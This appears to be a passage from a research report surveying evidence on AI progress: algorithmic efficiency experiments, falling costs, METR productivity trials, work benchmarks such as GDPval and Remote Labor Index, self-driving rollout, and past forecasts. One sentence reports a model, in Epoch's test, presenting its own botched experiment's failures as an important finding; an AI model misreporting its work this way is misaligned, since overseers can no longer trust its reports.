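These figures don't show which improvements saved the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure the effect. They trained small transformers with older and newer versions of five components, including the optimiser (which adjusts the parameters during training) and the method for encoding word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

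Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM (an older network that reads text one token at a time) with the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. When the team combined the changes in one model, the saving was a factor of 7.9, because some of them overlap. Published estimates for other innovations, including better data, raise the total to about 76. The regression on 231 models had implied a 22,000-fold gain over the period, about 290 times as large.

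Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the savings grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted each family with

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times the compute therefore removes 19% of the avoidable loss for a transformer but only 14% for an LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows as the target gets harder, from 7.9-fold at an avoidable loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. Transformers with and without the later improvements had almost the same exponent, so those improvements save about the same proportion at any size.

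Extended to the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fits give these savings:

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes studied | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. The missing factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from data, the way models divide text into tokens, or many small innovations.

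The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, at least at small sizes, but weak evidence for the total of 3,360, which depends on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP is held fixed, the total falls to 485 when the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860 when it is 25% larger. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better.

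### What scale does to a single yearly rate

If savings depend on scale, no single rate of algorithmic progress applies to all developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms raised efficiency about 20-fold for a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law gives over ten years. For a developer at the frontier, the gain was thousands-fold.

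The rate also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time but no new algorithms. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year, because larger models benefit more from the transformer's better scaling. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it stays twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Some of the apparent progress from new algorithms may therefore come from growth in compute, which would then be counted twice.

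This directly affects the 2025 formula, because the formula holds k constant, while a design that scales better has a higher k. Ho and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said they didn't have enough data to test for it.

But scale can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for about a year with little growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

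### Retraining with old and new data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and model design separately. They trained models from scratch on different combinations of seven public model recipes and seven public text collections, representing the years from 2019 to 2025, with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses measured on different text collections aren't comparable.

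At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2) to the 2025 recipe (OLMo-2) cut it by a factor of 3.7. The product of these factors is 44, but the measured gain from changing both was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues also found a combined saving of about a third of the product. Combining gains from separate papers is therefore likely to overstate progress, even if every paper is right.

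The result supports *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025), though the experiment probably overstates the role of data. Small models have little capacity to waste, so careful filtering helps them more than it helps large ones. Many design improvements are also meant to keep large training runs stable and within memory, so they bring no benefit at 10^19 FLOP. Millidge saw signs in 2025 that new algorithms, including reinforcement learning and an optimiser called Muon, had begun to matter more.

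| Estimate | Fixed result | Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | retraining | 1.7 times | – |
| Patel and Han | ten easy benchmarks | retraining | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | loss on text | retraining and extrapolation | 2.1 times | 1.8–2.6 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | loss on text | records | 2.7 times | 1.5–64 (updated data) |
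| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | records | 3.5 times | – |
| Ho and colleagues | capability score | records | 6 times | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Intelligence Index score | records | 16 or 57 times | 2–200 |

The retraining experiments give lower rates than the records, but they are better evidence of cause because the researchers changed one thing and held the rest constant. They can show how much compute a particular recipe or text collection saves at a particular size, but not how much it saves in a run a million times larger. The language-model experiments also leave out post-training, including the roughly tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to early reasoning models.

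Records reflect post-training and large models, but also distillation and training aimed at the tests. In the review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is that the efficiency of training as a whole grows 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in design alone could explain such a large gain. The evidence for pretraining is more consistent with growth of two or three times a year, and the rate for post-training is unknown because developers publish so little about the compute they use for it.

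### The price of a fixed capability

Customers see efficiency gains as lower prices, but prices also fall for other reasons. In a public contest that began in 2017, the cost of training a network to a set accuracy on ImageNet fell 184-fold in under a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in the number of operations needed to reach that accuracy. Better use of the chips and cheaper cloud computing contributed to the rest of the drop in cost.

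For language models, the usual measure is the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. An appendix to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that this price fell by a median factor of 37 per year, or 82 with the author's weights. It also cites OpenAI's estimate of a factor of 40 per year, and Epoch AI's factors of 9, 40 and 900 per year for three levels of capability.

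A token isn't a finished piece of work, however, and reasoning models use many more tokens per answer:

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

If the price per token falls 40-fold but a task takes five times as many tokens, the task becomes only eight times cheaper. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. The two models cost about the same per token, but the newer one wrote so many more tokens that its answers cost more.

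In a separate 2025 paper, also quoted in the appendix, Gundlach and colleagues used the full cost of running each benchmark. They found that the price of a fixed score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Full cost is the better measure for anyone who wants a task done, and its rate of decline is several times lower than most of the per-token rates.

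The MIRI post argues that running costs matter little for catastrophic risk because they are usually small in absolute terms. Its example is a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. One commenter replied that costs do matter for the most demanding work that models can usefully do. The objection is reasonable, since a model may need hours of computation and several attempts to succeed at such work.

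Even the fall in cost per task partly reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at models that anyone can download and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, which left an efficiency gain of about three times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that this estimate rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short time, but still treats it as agreeing with the 2024 training estimate because the two are close.

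*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) is more sceptical, because one rate describes the cost of training a model and the other the cost of using it. The two can move in opposite directions, as they do when a developer trains a small model far beyond Chinchilla's ratio.

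## Trials and observations of AI in real work

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI or on which tasks, are the best way to find out whether cheaper and more capable models help people get more done at work. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity (2023)* describes an early trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Some of them had GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, and they took 56% less time than the others. But most programmers rarely write basic web servers from scratch, and the model behind Copilot had probably been trained on many similar ones.

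### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR's 2025 trial used work that the participants wanted to do anyway. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects who had worked on their project for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

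Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The measure was

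change in time = (mean time with AI allowed / mean time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes. Economics experts had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

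Some earlier experiments on real work found gains of 14–51%, but they measured output by counting lines of code, saved changes or submissions for review. AI can raise all three without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the list of tasks before random assignment.

The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI. A developer who always knew when AI would save time could have used it only then, so permission would hardly have slowed them down. The slowdown is therefore probably connected to the developers' mistaken beliefs about whether AI saved time. Some may also have accepted slower work because it was less tiring.

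Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, such as the size of the projects and the developers' limited experience with the tools (only 44% had used Cursor before). They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way on the other ten. The result is good evidence about experts working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. It can't show how AI affected beginners or people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, who probably had more to gain.

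### The tasks missing from the second trial

METR (2026) describes a larger trial that began in August 2025, with over 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI allowed, these ten took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

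METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30–50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

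A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The saving across all 100 tasks is 21.5%, but if the developer submits only the first 70, even a perfect trial will measure a saving of 5%.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

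*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)* tries to estimate the time savings hidden by selection. Its estimates range from about 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with roughly 6% overall in METR's data. One adjustment for both missing tasks and missing developers gives 20%. The author deliberately chose values that lean towards large savings, so 20% shows how much selection might hide and isn't a best guess.

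METR is considering several other designs. Randomly assigning each developer to work either with or without AI would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would solve that problem but sacrifice realism, which was the main strength of the 2025 trial.

### Tests built from paid work

Another approach is to give a model a whole professional task and compare its result with a person's. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's result with the expert's without knowing which was which.

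When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, which has longer assignments, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a separate version in which models work as agents. Claude Fable 5 led that version in June with a rating of 1,932, but the rating only compares models with one another, so it doesn't measure how close any of them is to an expert.

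Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports two important weaknesses that the research firm SemiAnalysis identified in the original GDPval. Each prompt contains all the information the model needs, whereas finding the relevant information is a large part of most jobs. The human graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

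Scores are far lower on another test of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses freelance projects from fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. One project requires a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, judge whether each AI result is at least as good as a professional's.

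When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent passed six projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had passed 35 of the 218 projects it could attempt before the US government restricted access to the model, or 16.1%. Counting the projects it couldn't attempt as failures would lower its score to 14.6%. On a test of this size, chance could move a score by about five percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the rise from six projects to 35.

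The gap between 83% and 16% is partly due to the kinds of work tested. Many freelance projects require design or video software, which agents use poorly, while most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Neither test samples the economy at random or includes the months of dealing with colleagues and clients that surround a task, so neither percentage measures the share of paid work that AI could take over.

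Researchers at Epoch AI tested models on tasks from their own jobs. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks to the best agents then available, and they failed all of them. The organisation later turned this into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research planning. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account.

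In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), work by the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. The researchers still count this as failure because they would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, although it had many examples to follow.

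Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six models fell short of the employee standard, including the two in the title, which then led the Epoch Capabilities Index.

These tasks come from one small research organisation, so the results are weak evidence about AI's abilities in sales or nursing. Epoch also changes the tasks as models improve. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping solved tasks makes the test more useful for finding the current limits of AI, but it also means that results over time will understate progress.

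### Counting code and finished software

Researchers can also observe what people produce when they have AI, instead of setting them tasks. Public software projects make this easy because they record every change. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Code writes about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, a code-hosting site. This figure measures how much the tool is used, not how valuable the changes are.

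Coding activity can rise faster than the output of finished software. Suppose AI raised coding activity on a group of projects by 180% but their releases by only 30%. Coding activity per release would then be about 2.2 times its earlier level (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2). The releases might be larger, or AI might have produced a lot of code that nobody kept.

Another possibility is that writing code was never the slowest part. If coding takes up a share s of the work on a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else changes, then

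releases per unit of time = 1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8)

This gives a 30% rise when s is about 0.36, so the two numbers would be consistent if programmers spent a little over a third of their effort writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. Totals alone aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from the others.

Output studies can follow far more people than a trial can, but they have to separate the effect of AI from the differences between people who adopt it and people who don't. Trials avoid this problem by assigning people at random. Output studies also miss a lot of value, because a company's internal software may never be released publicly and a new program may take years to gain users.

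### Self-driving cars from 2015 to now

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a long delay between demonstrating an AI system and offering it as a service. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car without a steering wheel or pedals.

Carmakers expected driverless cars to reach ordinary customers soon. Elon Musk told *Fortune* in December 2015 that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years, and in October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without human intervention by the end of 2017. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021. General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch a large driverless service in cities in 2019.

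None of them met these dates. Ford closed its self-driving venture Argo AI in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car, and began offering some rides without an employee on board in January 2026.

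Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, first offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. By the end of 2025 it was also carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In February 2026 Waymo reported over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025. Public service began in one area about five years after Mahan's ride and reached several large cities after about ten.

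A self-driving car that fails once in 1,000 trips will almost always complete a one-trip demonstration. At the same failure rate, a service that provides 400,000 rides a week would have 400 failures every week.

Proving safety also takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, it would have to drive the following distance without a single death:

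miles = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover enough miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so Waymo could compare injury rates sooner. In its own analysis, it found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

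Rare situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. So many Waymo cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do that some stopped and blocked junctions, and the company suspended the service.

Most office work differs from driving in ways that should shorten the delay. Mistakes are rarely fatal, people can check the work before using it, and a company can distribute new software to millions of customers in a day. ChatGPT reached mass use within weeks of its release. Self-driving is a better guide to jobs in which mistakes have serious consequences and nobody has time to correct them. Even for those jobs, it is only one case, and people remember it partly because the delay was so long.

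### Why good test results may not save time

Reliability is part of the explanation outside driving too. Artificial Analysis's AA-AnalystAgent requires a model to answer each spreadsheet or report question correctly every time. OpenAI, quoted by IBTimes UK, says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt could be as high as 91% (0.91^5 ≈ 0.62), but an accountant responsible for the figures would care more about the 62.5%.

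Most jobs also depend on context that nobody has written into a prompt. In the AA-Briefcase benchmark, models work on projects that would take a person several weeks and must search thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 fully solved 3% of the tasks, and that on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met even half of the criteria.

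GDPx, which SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, has 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners. In one task, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company, and the model has to find the facts in around 2,000 files. Under30CEO reported that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
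| GDPval | a prompt with all the details | as good as an expert's work | 83.0% (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | a client's brief and files | as good as a professional's work | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| GDPx | a simulated workplace | passing the task | 12% (early November 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | thousands of scattered files | meeting every criterion | 3% (mid-2026) |

Scores fall as models have to find out more for themselves, but the tests also differ in what counts as success and which fields they cover. AA-Briefcase requires perfect work, while GDPval counts a tie with an expert as success. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that tests should focus on work valuable enough to justify the most expensive models, and they deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate. The low scores on GDPx therefore come from particularly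 difficult work.

Checking an AI's work can use up the time it saves. Suppose a person needs T minutes to do a task alone, i minutes to instruct a model and c minutes to check the result, and has to do the task from scratch when the model fails. If the model succeeds with probability p,

expected time = i + c + (1 − p) × T

The model saves time only when its success rate, p, is greater than (i + c) / T, where i is the time spent instructing it, c is the time spent checking its work, and T is the time the person would need to do the task alone. With 15 minutes of instruction and 30 of checking, a two-hour task breaks even at a success rate of 37.5%. For an expert who could do the same task in one hour, the break-even rate is 75%. This may help explain why a useful tool slowed down the developers in METR's trial, who knew their own code very well.

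Errors also get harder to find as models improve. On a freelance architecture project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D design was flawed, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice. AI judges missed so many of these faults that they gave GPT-5.5 scores almost three times too high, according to The Decoder. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

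Even when AI writes correct code, someone in the organisation still has to review it, decide whether to release it and support the people who use it. To get the full benefit, a firm may need to change all of these steps as well as adopt new software.

### Whether the evidence is simply out of date

A common objection to studies of real work is that they describe models people have already stopped using. The tools changed even during the first METR trial, which ended in June 2025. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant could believe that AI had slowed him down in the early months but found that much harder to believe of the newer models. His impression deserves some weight, although the developers in that trial misjudged AI's effect by nearly 40 percentage points.

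The scores on freelance projects support the reply better. They rose more than sixfold in about eight months, so a result from late 2025 was badly out of date by the following summer. Recruiting people for a trial also takes months, and firms take even longer to reorganise.

But delay can't explain Epoch's November result, which came from that month's leading models. It also can't explain why the same model could rank near the top of most benchmarks but complete only 3% of the AA-Briefcase tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports a similar result from July 2026. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a test from professionals' assignments to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. The agents completed about one in four of the assignments.

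AI models can improve rapidly and still have only a small effect on work if most of their value comes once people can use their output without redoing it. Hong and colleagues expect economic effects to grow as models reach that point on one task after another, as they did with Epoch's basic charts. If they are right, a model's average score will be a poor guide to when its effects appear, because an employer may gain very little from a rise from 40% to 65% but a great deal from a rise from 90% to 100%.

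## Past forecasts compared with what happened

People have forecast AI progress for decades, and many of the dates they predicted have now passed. How those forecasts turned out is the most direct evidence on whether past progress can be used to predict future progress. The forecasts that can be checked come mainly from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting contests, and extrapolated trends.

### Surveys of AI researchers

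For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when high-level machine intelligence would exist. They defined this as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The average date for a 50% chance was 2081, much later than the median, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people chose very late ones. Both figures exclude the 4% who answered "never".

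Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median forecast was 2040. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The overall median therefore depends partly on which groups were most willing to reply.

The 10% date of 2022 passed without such a machine, but this is little evidence of the survey's accuracy or inaccuracy, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have nine out of ten such dates pass without the predicted event.

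Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll from around 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists. The most common prediction was that computers would take more than 50 years to match adult human intelligence, which turned out to be right. A sizeable minority expected them to do so within 20 years.

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its definition of HLMI is stricter, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first survey appears in Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the third in Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site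 Portfolio gives the dates of that survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all jobs can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

To get these dates, the researchers ask each person for three pairs, each a year and a probability, and fit a smooth curve through them. They average everyone's curves and find the year when the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, but the date moved to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

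Nobody can check the HLMI dates yet, but the revisions are informative. A forecaster who has already taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The HLMI date moved earlier all three times, by 1, 13 and 5 years, which suggests that the 2016 and 2022 respondents underestimated how fast AI would progress. This is weak evidence because the surveys asked different people and most of the change came in one step, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

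The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, half the respondents were given probabilities and asked by what year HLMI would be that likely. Their answers put the 50% date 17 years away. The other half were given years and asked how likely HLMI was by then, which put the 50% date 34 years away. The published date combines the two with equal weight because, according to Grace and colleagues, nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers.

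Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The forecast date for automating all jobs was 69 years later than the date for all tasks in the 2023 survey, and 56 years later in the 2024 survey, even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or nearly so. The people asked about jobs had first considered four specific ones, such as surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious, or respondents may have counted physical work only when asked about jobs. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts suggests combining the two questions and reporting a range, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

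The long-range dates also seem only loosely connected to the same researchers' near-term expectations. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved by an average of only one year, and 11 moved later.

It is also hard to know whom the surveys represent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups it could compare responded at similar rates. But according to Portfolio, only 10% of the 19,874 addresses contacted in 2024 produced a reply. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

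### The 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. The table gives the 50% date for 12 milestones whose outcomes are fairly clear or whose dates are still far off.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | late; not done by spring 2020 |
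| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | roughly on time; beat elite professionals at one form of poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 2022 | late; not shown by the end of 2025 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | partly met; beat a strong professional in 2018 |
| Translate as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | roughly on time; clearly met in most tested languages by 2025 |
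| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | early; 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | late; not shown by the end of 2025 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | early; 2020 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | early; about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | early; 2025 |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 | not yet due |
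| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | not yet due; no agreed test |

Many of these outcomes require some judgment. The 2016 survey counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year. In *atari early* (2020), Grace examined whether DeepMind's Agent57 had met the Atari milestone. The program beat the human baseline on 57 games, but there are hundreds of Atari games. Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so she concluded that a well-funded laboratory could probably handle the others within a year, which was enough to meet the survey's definition. The median respondent had given the milestone only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021.

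The poker result is harder to judge. In 2019 a program beat elite players at six-player Texas hold'em, but the World Series of Poker includes other forms of the game. One commenter on Grace's post pointed out that World Series tables seat nine or ten players, and another that the programs don't try to exploit weak opponents. In StarCraft, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player who seems to have ranked 13th in a world series. This showed that AlphaStar could play at a high professional level, but not that it could beat the best players. How it compares with humans also depends on how fast it is allowed to give commands.

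The last two early results were much clearer. GPT-4 earned the top grade on an American school history exam with essay questions in March 2023. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. Although the model used a lot of inference compute and the problems had been public for almost a year, the result came about 25 years ahead of the forecast.

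Of the nine milestones with dates up to 2026, three came early, three came late, and three were roughly on time or only partly met. This is a respectable record, since a date given a 50% chance should be too early about half the time. But the errors follow a pattern. Writing, programming and Atari came early, while two of the three late milestones need robot hands. The third was Angry Birds, a computer game that attracted far less research than Atari. Grace noticed that the Angry Birds contest's website cited the survey's forecast as a reason to do better.

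### Forecasting contests

In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind, a forecasting company that offered prizes for accuracy, to forecast benchmark scores. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the median forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
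| Something-Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with deliberately altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters underestimated both language benchmarks, came close on video, and overestimated resistance to pictures altered to fool the system. The size of the MATH error is partly due to the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores, because the best score at launch, 6.9%, was still on its flat part. The usual way to straighten such a curve is to convert each score p to its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

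forecast gain: −1.93 − (−2.60) = 0.67

actual gain: 0.01 − (−2.60) = 2.61

By this measure, progress was nearly four times as large as forecast. The forecasters had expected a score of about 50% in 2025, three years later than it happened. Google's Minerva set the record after extra training on scientific and mathematical text, and it wrote out its working. Neither technique required much more computing power than the largest existing models had used, so a forecast based only on the growth of compute would also have missed the gain.

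The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts over longer periods in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent results in earlier forecasting contests. The other 80 were experts in AI or in subjects such as biology and nuclear weapons. Participants forecast alone and in teams, and tried to persuade one another.

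The institute's 2025 scoring of the short-term questions showed that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU. They overestimated how fast some climate technologies would advance, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

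The superforecasters' usual methods may have hurt their forecasts here. They tend to start from how often similar events have happened and to distrust dramatic change. This works well for elections and wars, but less well when a technology improves several times faster than the historical examples they start from.

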